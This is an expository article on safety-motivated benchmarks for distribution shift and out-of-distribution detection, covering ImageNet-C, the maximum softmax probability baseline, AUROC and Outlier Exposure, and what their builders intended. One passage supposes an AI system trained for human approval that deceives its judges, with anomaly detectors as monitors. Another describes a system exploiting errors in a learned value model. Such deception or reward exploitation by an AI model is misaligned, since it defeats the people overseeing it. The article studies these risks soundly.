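# Safety-motivated benchmarks for distribution shift and out-of-distribution detection, and their influence on machine learning research

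## Distribution shift, unfamiliar inputs and the role of benchmarks

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model is trained on and the data it receives in use. A model that learned to recognise animals from sharp daytime photographs may later receive blurred photographs, drawings, or pictures of things that are not animals. Models often do much worse on such inputs, and often with no drop in confidence to warn users. Researchers call inputs from the same source as the training data "in-distribution" and those from a different source "out-of-distribution" (OOD).

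From 2016 on, some researchers who worried about the safety of advanced AI built public benchmarks that test how models behave under distribution shift, and many other researchers used them. It is harder to establish how much these benchmarks changed research or the models people rely on, and the answer depends on how classifiers learn and how the field measures progress.

### What a test score measures

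An image classifier is a function that takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. A classifier of cats and dogs might return 0.9 for dog and 0.1 for cat, and its answer is the class with the higher probability. The function is a neural network, a formula with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train it on labelled photographs by repeatedly making small changes to those numbers to reduce its errors. They then measure its accuracy on a test set of labelled photographs that they kept out of training, because a network that had only memorized its training labels would score perfectly on the photographs it was trained on.

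The best-known dataset of this kind is ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how part of it became a yearly contest, starting in 2010. The organisers chose 1,000 categories, eventually including 120 dog breeds, searched the web for pictures of each, and paid online workers to vote on whether each picture showed the object. This gave about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images for checking work in progress, and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept hidden. They gathered the validation and test images in the same way as the training images and split them at random.

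According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning "top-5" error, the share of images whose label is not among the classifier's five best guesses, fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human. The organisers then retired the classification contest.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out what such a number licenses. The test error of a model $f$ is an average over $n$ labelled examples,

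$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its correct label, and $\ell$ is, in the simplest case, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. What people want to know is the expected error $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, the average over everything the source could produce. The first number is a good estimate of the second if the test examples are independent of the model, if they are independent draws from one distribution, and if there are enough of them. All of this concerns one distribution. The statistics offer no guarantee about photographs from anywhere else.

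"Anywhere else" can be very close by. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the ImageNet test set as faithfully as they could, with the same photo-sharing site, a similar range of upload dates and the same labelling instructions. On the 10,000 new images, models lost roughly 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. Chance could explain only about one point. Another suspect was overfitting, since researchers had spent years tuning models against the old test images. But in that case the newest models, with the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most, and they lost slightly less. The fitted line was

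$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2,$$

in percentage points, so a model at 70% drops to 57.5% and a model at 80% drops to 68.6%. That left some difference between the two sets of images. Recht and colleagues could recover almost the original accuracies by keeping only the easiest of their candidate pictures. The ranking of the models barely moved.

Training that raises a model's accuracy on familiar inputs can also lower its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) includes results for CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from captioned images on the internet. Ordinary further training on ImageNet raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 68.35% to 81.30%, but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, from 77.6% to 65.6%.

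### A blurred dog and an airplane

Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier receives a blurred photograph of a dog. The pixels are unlike anything in training, but "dog" is still the right answer. This is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct labels still apply. Now suppose it receives a photograph of an airplane. This is semantic shift, in which the input belongs to a class absent from training. Neither label is right, but the classifier has no "neither" option and its two probabilities must add up to one. Its training did nothing to discourage confidence on such inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it may even be confident about the airplane if the picture happens to contain features that separate cats from dogs.

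An engineer can want the model to withstand the change and still answer "dog", or want the system to detect the change and flag it, so that it can abstain or ask a person. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) classify the first goal as robustness and the second as monitoring. They add that a detector with too many false alarms will wear out the people who respond to it.

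Only detection helps with the airplane, but researchers disagree about what a detector should do with the blurred dog. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) treats flagging a familiar object in unfamiliar conditions as a mistake, because a good model should generalise to it. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a vision system at night, where the categories are familiar but accuracy probably drops, and calls for detecting such shifts as well. Both positions seem reasonable. Which one fits depends on whether the model still classifies the dog correctly, and in use there is usually no label to check against. A detection score therefore means little unless it is clear which inputs the detector should flag.

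Asking for help can also cause delays when many requests arrive at once. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's driverless cars, which treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes ask for confirmation first, and the sudden surge in requests created a backlog. Some cars had to wait, which added to the congestion. The procedure had worked in smaller outages. Waymo's remedy was to give the cars more information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively, relying somewhat less on help and more on their own ability to handle the change.

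### How a shared score organises competition

Benchmarks let laboratories compare their models by testing them under the same conditions, rather than each on its own images. Freiesleben and Zezulka list four components of a benchmark: a learning problem, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. They trace this arrangement to DARPA, the US military's research agency, which had funded decades of AI projects that fell short of their promises and had no good way to tell whether the field was advancing. In the late 1980s, DARPA moved researchers onto concrete tasks with public training data and unseen test data.

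The same arrangement now governs much of what gets published. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the phrase "iron rule" for the machine learning norm that a new method is justified mainly by beating the best existing score on a relevant benchmark. Anyone with the data and enough computing power can enter, and other people recognise an improvement as a result. Whoever builds a popular benchmark therefore gets some say over what strangers work on, without having to persuade them one by one. Moritz Hardt's *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes.

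Hardt also argues that the useful product of the ImageNet era was the ranking of models. Rankings carried over well from one dataset to another, but absolute accuracies did not. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports a criticism by Koch and Peterson that when only record scores earn prestigious publications, scientists are safest making small improvements to proven methods. A benchmark could therefore attract a lot of such work but few new ideas.

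To test a model under distribution shift, designers take the test images from a different source than the training images. The score is then a fair estimate of accuracy on that source, for instance photographs with one particular kind of digital blur. Claiming that the score also predicts accuracy in rain or with a new camera requires separate evidence.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016, six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The paper listed five research problems about accidents in machine learning, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Much public discussion of the subject had dealt with superintelligent agents pursuing badly specified goals. Amodei and colleagues thought they could make their case without such scenarios, which tended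 to produce imprecise speculation. They wanted problems that people could run experiments on immediately. The five they chose were harmful side effects, the gaming of reward functions, the supervision of systems whose behaviour is expensive to evaluate, safe exploration by systems that learn through trial and error, and robustness to distributional shift.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a model trained on a distribution $p_0$ and deployed on a possibly different distribution $p^*$. Engineers have plenty of labelled data from $p_0$ and little or none from $p^*$. The model should often perform well on $p^*$, and it should also detect "when it is performing badly", ideally so that it can act conservatively or ask a human.

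They considered this a safety problem because a system could be both wrong and confident. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, but it is often highly confident in its wrong transcriptions, which is harder to manage than the errors alone. A medical classifier might give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody sends the case to a doctor. A system controlling a power grid might wrongly but confidently conclude that a region is short of power, and overload it. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet and tries to wash one with soap. They also noted that a safety check that relies on a trained model, such as a check that a route is clear, can fail without warning in the same way.

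None of this requires advanced AI, so mainstream researchers found the argument easy to accept, and hospitals, carmakers and speech companies had reasons to work on the problem even without a safety community.

Amodei and colleagues reviewed several existing approaches and found gaps in each. One was importance weighting, which counts each training example in proportion to $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$. If blurred photographs make up 1% of the training data and 50% of the data in use, each blurred training photograph counts 50 times. The estimate becomes very unstable when the two distributions are far apart, because a handful of examples then dominate it. The method also assumes covariate shift, $p_0(y|x) = p^*(y|x)$, meaning that the same input still calls for the same label. They objected that this assumption is very strong and untestable, so it could itself lead to silent failures.

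The 2016 agenda came with no dataset, but it proposed an experiment that was close to a benchmark. Researchers would train a leading speech system on a standard dataset, then test whether its stated confidence matched its accuracy on other test sets, such as noisy and accented speech. Later that year, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) cited the agenda in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They proposed the maximum softmax probability, the probability a classifier gives to its top class, as a simple score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, came later. Li and colleagues describe the agenda as a call to action. The order of events fits that description, but a citation cannot show what Hendrycks and Gimpel would have worked on without the agenda.

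### What "the benchmarks worked" could mean

The claim that these benchmarks worked can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

1. Researchers paid attention. Citations and downloads bear on this directly and are easy to count. Many citations are passing remarks in an introduction, so the counts say little about what anyone then did.

2. Researchers built new methods. This takes papers that propose a technique and try it on the benchmark. It also takes some sign that the technique helps with shifts its inventors did not tune it for, since otherwise the method may only fit the test.

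3. Deployed or leading models changed. Here the evidence has to come from how companies train their models. ImageNet itself has a good case: Freiesleben and Zezulka note that researchers adopted dropout and batch normalisation, two techniques for training neural networks, because they raised ImageNet scores. A robustness score in a company's report on a new model is weaker evidence, because the company may have run the test after all the decisions were made.

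4. Systems became safer. That would mean fewer confident errors in use, or requests for human help that arrive when they should and get an answer in time. Records like Waymo's account of the blackout bear on this, and leaderboards mostly do not. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) paired three of the original problems with real-world cases in order to look for aspects that existing frameworks handle inadequately.

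Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to the benchmark. If companies train larger models on far more varied images because customers want better products, accuracy on blurred images of dogs will probably improve anyway, and the gain will appear on the leaderboard as progress on robustness. Assessing each of the four claims therefore requires asking what researchers and companies would have done if nobody had built the benchmark.

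## What the benchmark builders said they were trying to do

Calling these benchmarks safety-motivated is a claim about what a few people intended, and most of the evidence is what those people wrote. They wrote some of it when they released the benchmarks, but the more explicit statements came later, in 2021 and 2022, and people tend to remember their reasons as tidier than they were, especially when a project has gone well. Even a candid statement made at the time shows only what its author wanted, not what effect the benchmark had.

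### Statements from 2015 to 2019

The earliest statements come from Thomas Dietterich, a computer science professor at Oregon State University who later co-created ImageNet-C. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Dietterich welcomed the money in a university press release and said that the risks of AI were getting long-overdue attention. He thought that machines trying to exterminate humanity were more science fiction than fact, but he worried that complex algorithms would make mistakes in high-stakes jobs such as driving cars or operating weapons, and that people would use AI for cyberattacks.

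The institute then chose his team for a $200,000 grant. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, reproduces the project summary. Dietterich distinguished "known unknowns", which a system can assign probabilities to, from "unknown unknowns", which its designers never modelled. He proposed algorithms that would detect unexpected changes, act cautiously and ask people for help. They would rule out unsafe outcomes before pursuing their goal. In early experiments, his team found that as training data grew, one common type of classifier came to assign objects from new classes to known classes with very high confidence. As part of this safety project, the team also rebuilt its own benchmarks for anomaly detection, though the immediate reason was partly that journal reviewers had criticised an earlier draft.

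In their baseline paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, also from 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that classifiers that fail silently could cause serious accidents, and that such failures could limit adoption. They gave the example of medicine, where unflagged misdiagnoses might hold back the use of machine learning. They also wrote that knowing when a model has made a mistake is "of great concern to AI Safety", citing "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The version now in circulation is a 2018 revision, so the exact wording may date from after 2016.

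A single sentence with a citation is weak evidence of motive, since authors often cite an agenda to make their topic look timely. There is much clearer evidence that the benchmark builders wanted other researchers to work on these problems. Hendrycks and Gimpel listed their choice of standard tasks and metrics as a separate contribution, called the tasks underexplored, and hoped that others would take them up and beat the baseline.

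Three years later, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark of images corrupted by effects such as snow and fog. On safety, they wrote only of "safety-critical applications", and they did not cite the 2016 agenda. They also gave a reason unrelated to safety: accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was nearing its ceiling, and accuracy on corrupted ones might better measure future progress in representation learning, the study of how networks turn raw pixels into useful features. A reader could easily have missed the connection to AI safety research. The only sign of it is in the acknowledgements, where they thank the Future of Life Institute for a grant, quite possibly the one Dietterich already held.

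When researchers each choose their own corruptions, they can report only the ones that a favoured method handles well, or switch to different ones when a rival method catches up. Hendrycks and Dietterich hoped that a fixed set would prevent this. They also discouraged training on the test corruptions and supplied four extra ones for tuning, which suggests that they expected others to compete on the benchmark.

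### Statements from 2020 to 2022

In May 2020 Hendrycks won a doctoral fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funded work on risks from advanced AI. According to Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, Open Philanthropy chose ten students from more than 380 applicants, and one criterion was their interest in making AI's long-term, large-scale impacts a central focus of their research. The award is useful evidence because people outside the project judged his interests, but it came after he had published both the baseline and ImageNet-C, so it cannot have paid for either.

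The first full public statement of the safety case was "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" in 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues defined their subject as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks are rare events with severe consequences. They gave three reasons for starting early:

- Engineers make most of the decisions that determine a system's safety early in its development. They cited a report for the US Department of Defense that put the share at about 75% of the most critical ones.
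- Methods for making ordinary software safe may not carry over to systems that learn their behaviour from data.
- Competition can push companies to cut corners, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people.

They then proposed work on robustness and monitoring, as well as on alignment (giving systems the right objectives) and "systemic safety", which concerns the setting in which people use AI, including computer security and the quality of institutional decisions.

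Their examples of robustness problems included the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions and wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. They also noted that a driver should ignore some stop signs, such as one printed on a shirt. They asked researchers to build more benchmarks, with shifts extreme enough to challenge people and cause large drops in accuracy.

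Hendrycks and colleagues saw uses for anomaly detection well beyond recognising photographs from the wrong dataset. If a system is trained to win human approval, deceiving the people who judge it may be an effective way to win, and they may not notice. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that anomaly detectors could help spot the deception, watch for unexpected behaviour and indicate when to intervene. This gives detection research a role in controlling advanced AI, but it assumes that techniques for spotting odd images can also help detect odd strategies. They acknowledged that detectors for large-scale images still could not reliably recognise random noise as anomalous.

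In 2022 Hendrycks explained why the 2021 paper had been so restrained. He and Thomas Woodside were writing *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of essays for online forums about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. In the fifth essay, they said the paper was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. If the same was true in 2019, we can infer little about motives from the lack of any mention of safety in the ImageNet-C paper. But this also makes a safety motive hard to check, because it would fit both a paper that mentions safety and one that doesn't.

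The fifth essay also gives an existential-risk argument for adversarial robustness, which is resistance to inputs optimised to cause mistakes. Engineers may one day train one AI system to estimate what people value and another to maximise the first system's score. The second system would then be searching for errors in the estimate, and it might exploit any it found. This would be harder if the first system were highly reliable. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguished this worst case from what ImageNet-C measures, which is average performance on corruptions not tailored to the classifier. A network could classify foggy images well and still fail on inputs optimised to fool it. The published image benchmark is therefore less closely connected to the existential-risk argument than the shared word "robustness" suggests.

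In his doctoral dissertation, *Machine Learning Safety*, Hendrycks (2022) said his research aimed to steer machine learning in a safer direction. He wrote that he and Gimpel had "sought to reinvigorate" anomaly detection, his broader name for out-of-distribution detection. By his account, little work on anomaly detection used deep networks in 2016, and models that tried to estimate an input's probability spotted anomalies barely better than chance. Progress in the area was also separate from the main competition on datasets such as ImageNet and CIFAR. He and Gimpel therefore reused existing classification datasets, so that other researchers could apply what they already knew about them.

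He listed several design choices for ImageNet-C. Standardising the corruptions limited cherry-picking and shifting criteria for success. Including many corruptions made the benchmark harder to game and helped filter out less useful methods. Building on ImageNet let people test the many classifiers that already existed.

Most of this agrees with what Hendrycks and his co-authors had published at the time, so the account of the design is credible. The 2016 paper used well-studied tasks and invited competition. The 2019 paper named the same two abuses and argued that many diverse corruptions would make a better score a sign of general improvement. The early papers give much less support for the overall purpose of steering the field towards safety. A short biography in the *Pragmatic AI Safety* series gives more. It reports that an acquaintance had advised Hendrycks to go into AI to reduce existential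 risk, and that he chose this over becoming a trader and donating his earnings. This is the most direct statement of a personal motive, but it was written in retrospect.

### The theory of influence

Hendrycks and Woodside argued in 2022 that metrics drive machine learning. In their view, a score that anyone can compute turns a vague concern into a task and lets people notice small gains, which can accumulate. They concluded that anyone who wants researchers to work on a neglected problem should start by defining a good measure of it.

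Hendrycks and Woodside added that datasets can outlast methods. In machine learning, a new technique sometimes makes most earlier ones irrelevant. This happened in computer vision after 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin, and later in language processing. They asked readers to imagine caring about AI safety in the late 2000s. It is hard to think of an algorithm someone could have invented then that would still have been useful in 2022, but a dataset or a community of researchers might have lasted.

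ImageNet, which dates from 2009, is a good example of a dataset that has lasted. The dissertation describes another, a collection of natural photographs that ResNets, a standard type of network, misclassified. Hendrycks and his co-authors found that vision transformers, which have a very different design, struggled with them too, so the test remained difficult after at least one change of architecture. However, most datasets are also forgotten, so comparing the remembered ones with forgotten methods exaggerates how long datasets last.

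*Devising ML Metrics*, which Woodside helped draft for the Center for AI Safety, the research organisation that Hendrycks directs, argues that a benchmark's qualities combine by multiplication. A benchmark has to be easy to use, cheap to run, hard to game, connected to a real problem and open to improvement by new methods, among other things, and one serious weakness can prevent it from having any impact. As an illustration, suppose that seven qualities each get a score between 0 and 1 and that influence is their product. Seven scores of 0.9 give $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$. If one of them drops to 0.1 and the rest stay the same, the product falls to about 0.05.

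Popular benchmarks also tend to become more popular, because researchers prefer benchmarks that let them compare their results with many earlier ones. Together these effects should produce something like a power law, in which a few benchmarks get most of the use. Hendrycks and Woodside reported a similar pattern for papers. Among those published in 2016 at twelve conferences, the top 1% had received 52.7% of the citations and the bottom half 2.8%. If benchmarks behave like this, a few successes from one group could reflect skill, luck or early fame, and good intentions won't explain why some benchmarks succeeded and others failed.

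The Center for AI Safety turned the theory into practical advice:

- Use enough test examples, usually at least a few thousand, to detect a one-point improvement reliably.
- Report one familiar number, with a clear floor and ceiling.
- Write code that other people can run without much training.
- Publish a trivial baseline together with a method that beats it, to show that progress is possible.
- Start from a task on which current systems score low, since at 90% researchers will assume that little is left to do.

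The early papers followed many of these rules. Hendrycks and Gimpel, for instance, supplied both a simple baseline and a method that beat it on some tasks. But they did not follow all of the rules. Their detection score was the chance that a detector ranks a random familiar example above a random unfamiliar one, and the simple baseline already reached 90% or more on their main image tests. The rules look like lessons Hendrycks drew partly from experience, rather than a plan he had in 2016.

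By Hendrycks's count, only about 2% of the papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, were related to safety. He and Woodside thought that most researchers disliked talk of human-level AI and its dangers but considered reliability and uncertainty respectable subjects. They also thought that many chose problems more for being interesting than for being useful. The last part of the theory is that a benchmark suits such researchers, because they can work on it without accepting any argument about extinction.

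Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged that, as a result, people who do not share the original purpose may take the research in a direction that no longer serves it. They concluded that researchers and funders who care about existential risk have to keep maintaining the area. *Devising ML Metrics* describes one way the research can go wrong, in which researchers exploit a peculiarity of a benchmark and peer reviewers sometimes don't know enough to object. It recommends that people who understand the problem keep producing good work on it.

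ImageNet-C fits poorly with another principle of the series. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted safety researchers to show by measurement that their work did not make AI more capable in general. But Hendrycks and Dietterich had recommended ImageNet-C partly as a gauge of general progress, and had reported that larger networks did better on it. So in 2019 they were not applying all of the 2022 theory, whatever else they intended.

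### Is safety more than good metrics?

One reader of the series objected that this approach reduces AI safety to finding good metrics for safe behaviour. They agreed that AI safety can attract attention but did not think attention was enough to produce progress. They also wanted more theory, so that people could understand a system well enough to notice dangers no benchmark covers.

Woodside replied that the essay was meant to explain how machine learning advances. He argued that mathematical theory had produced little of practical use in deep learning, so he did not expect it to do much better for safety. He accepted that anyone who thinks trial-and-error engineering can never make AI safe should work on theory, but he did not hold that view himself. The critic answered that theorists had predicted failures that later appeared in real systems, and that plenty of people were already doing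 the engineering.

The exchange became an argument about theory and engineering, and the point about attention got lost. Elsewhere the series treats metrics as only one part of safety, alongside incentives and organisational habits, and concedes that many alignment problems are not yet concrete, so the charge that it reduces safety to metrics seems too strong. But the doubt about attention also applies to benchmarks, because a popular one may attract a lot of work without making any system safer, unless higher scores go with safer behaviour.

 

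### Co-authors and funders

Jacob Steinhardt has the clearest record of work on AI safety among Hendrycks's collaborators. He co-wrote both "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", and chaired Hendrycks's dissertation committee. Open Philanthropy named him one of its technical advisers on AI safety. He also co-wrote the papers that introduced ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, but not the baseline or ImageNet-C papers.

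Dietterich wanted safer AI and accepted money from a funder concerned with catastrophe, but he was worried about ordinary errors. Gimpel's reasons are known only from what he and Hendrycks wrote together. Similarly, little is known about why most of the thirteen people who wrote the ImageNet-R paper worked on it, beyond what the paper says. Some may simply have found the problem interesting.

Funding is an imperfect guide to motive too. Hendrycks acknowledges fellowships from both Open Philanthropy and the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research in many fields. Researchers can also describe existing work as safety research when money becomes available. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to the grant programme that supported Dietterich. A year and a half into the projects, its staff had become more concerned about researchers who would propose safety work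 in name only and carry on with what they would have done anyway.

They mostly avoided naming projects, so nothing ties this concern to Dietterich. The distinction may not even be sharp in his case. He believed the main risk from AI was that systems would make mistakes in situations their designers had not foreseen, and a researcher with that view could do safety work by continuing to study anomaly detection.

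## The tests for detecting out-of-distribution inputs

The 2016 baseline, the maximum softmax probability, is useful for detection only if it tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested whether it is lower, and whether the gap is wide enough to tell the two kinds of input apart.

### The maximum softmax probability

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

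$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}},$$

where $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to one. Suppose a classifier of dogs, cats and birds gives a photograph the logits 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the probability of "dog" is 54.6/58.3, or 0.94. If the first logit were 2 instead of 4, the probability would be 0.67. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of the class probabilities, so it is 0.94 in the first case and 0.67 in the second.

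Hendrycks and Gimpel argued that classifiers seldom spread their probability evenly, even for meaningless inputs, because the exponential in the softmax function grows so fast that a small increase in one logit can change the probabilities a lot. They trained a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and gave it images of random noise. On average, it assigned a probability of 91% to its top digit.

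That figure is useless as an estimate of whether the image shows a digit, but it can still help with detection if real digits usually get an even higher figure. An engineer would choose a threshold and flag every input whose MSP falls below it.

### Scoring a detector without choosing a threshold

Suppose a classifier gives four familiar images MSPs of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and three unfamiliar images 0.92, 0.70 and 0.50. (These numbers are invented.) The results depend on the threshold:

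| Threshold | Unfamiliar images flagged | Familiar images flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.80 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.93 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |

The best threshold depends on how harmful a missed anomaly is compared with a false alarm, which will differ between a hospital and a photo app. AUROC lets researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image has a higher maximum softmax probability (MSP) than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half.

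The four familiar and three unfamiliar images form 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. The familiar images at 0.99 and 0.95 each score higher than all three unfamiliar ones, the image at 0.90 scores higher than two, and the image at 0.60 scores higher than one. The familiar image therefore scores higher in 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of false alarms as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the share found by counting pairs.

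AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the example would leave it at 75%. This is why the MNIST network could be 91% confident on noise and still reach an AUROC of 90% at distinguishing noise from digits.

However, AUROC does not depend on how rare anomalies are. Suppose a detector catches 95% of anomalies and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar inputs. If 100 inputs in 100,000 are anomalies, it will flag 95 of them along with 4,995 familiar inputs, so fewer than 2% of its warnings will be right. If half the inputs were anomalies, 95% of its warnings would be right, but its AUROC would be the same. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported AUPR, the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of warnings that are right) against the share of anomalies caught. A detector that guesses at random gets an AUPR about equal to the share of anomalies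 in the test, so an AUPR is hard to interpret without knowing that share.

### Results in 2016

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the baseline on images, text and speech. These are some of their results:

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Average MSP on unfamiliar inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Random noise | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST digits | Printed characters | 92% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | Scene photographs | 72% | 95% |
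| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | Scene photographs | 56% | 91% |
| 15 newsgroup subjects | 5 other newsgroup subjects | 65% | 75% |
| Newswire text | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
| Newswire text | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 64% | 85% |

The baseline did well when the two sources were very different and badly when they were similar. The weblog result is not far above guessing, and Hendrycks and Gimpel noted that these examples were unusually close to the training data. The network's task was to label each word as a noun, verb and so on. Those labels still apply in weblogs, so this is covariate shift, whereas the scene photographs are mostly semantic shift. The 2016 tests grouped both kinds of shift together, but low detection is less worrying for the weblogs if the network still labels most words correctly.

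The paper's other task was to detect the classifier's mistakes on familiar inputs. On CIFAR-10, the MSP separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 93%.

To beat the maximum softmax probability (MSP) baseline, Hendrycks and Gimpel gave a classifier an extra component to reconstruct its input, and trained a small scorer to tell clean examples from artificially distorted ones. On a speech task with background noise and Chinese speech as the unfamiliar inputs, this raised the average AUROC from 80% to 97%, although the scorer had not been trained on those noises. The distortions barely raised the recogniser's error rate, from 29.7% to 30.4%, so its confidence gave little indication that the input had changed. The MSP drops when an input confuses the classifier, so it can miss one that is unfamiliar but easy to classify.

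### What made the baseline easy to adopt

Anyone with a trained classifier could compute the maximum softmax probability (MSP) from its normal output, without retraining it or collecting anomalies. For example, *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant diseases, uses a standard image network trained in the ordinary way on the disease classes. The negative of that network's MSP is the baseline for every other method in the comparison.

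The tests were easy to set up because they reused existing datasets. Ten datasets with no shared classes would give 90 tests, since each can supply the training data while any of the other nine supplies the unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel also released their code.

The 2016 paper suggested a basic selection of digits, small photographs, film reviews and tweets, but researchers could choose their own datasets and networks as long as they compared their method with the MSP of the same classifiers. It therefore standardised a comparison more than a dataset, which made it a looser kind of benchmark than ImageNet.

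The baseline has lasted partly because people can recompute it for almost any new classifier. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) uses it for models that make predictions from tables of data. But researchers could also choose test sets that suited their methods, a problem that Hendrycks and Dietterich later tried to prevent in ImageNet-C by fixing the corruptions. Researchers also tuned the settings of some later methods, including ODIN, separately for each kind of anomaly in the test, although in real use nobody knows in advance which kind will appear.

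### Outlier Exposure

To make classifiers less confident about unfamiliar inputs, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed showing them such inputs during training. The Future of Life Institute helped pay for the work. The method trains the classifier to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log f_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{OE}}}\left[-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\log f_c(x')\right],$$

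where $f_c(x)$ is the probability the classifier gives to class $c$, $k$ is the number of classes, $D_{\text{in}}$ is the ordinary training data and $D_{\text{OE}}$ is a collection of outliers.

The first term is the usual training loss, which is small when the correct class gets a high probability. The second applies to outliers and is smallest when every class gets the same probability, $1/k$. With two classes, the second term is 0.69 for an even split, 1.20 for a 90–10 split and 2.31 for a 99–1 split. The classifier therefore learns to spread its probability over all the classes when it receives an outlier, which lowers the MSP. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text. Hendrycks and colleagues tuned it on anomalies that did not appear in the final tests, and chose values that had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy.

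For CIFAR classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, and removed any pictures that were also in CIFAR. For classifiers of larger images, they used ImageNet's full collection of about 22,000 classes, leaving out the 1,000 classes of the contest. They then tested on anomalies from other datasets, including textures, scenes and noise. Besides AUROC, they reported FPR95, the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies.

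| Classifier | AUROC, MSP alone | AUROC with Outlier Exposure | FPR95, MSP alone | FPR95 with Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |

These gains are large, but they depend on the choice of outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy copies of images as outliers, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. Artificial images from a generative network raised the AUROC of one CIFAR-10 classifier only from 88.1% to 89.6%, while real outliers raised it to 97.2%. The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 classifier reached an AUPR of 78.5% with outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes and 85.1% with 30, and further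 classes added almost nothing. About 50,000 of the tiny web images worked nearly as well as the full collection.

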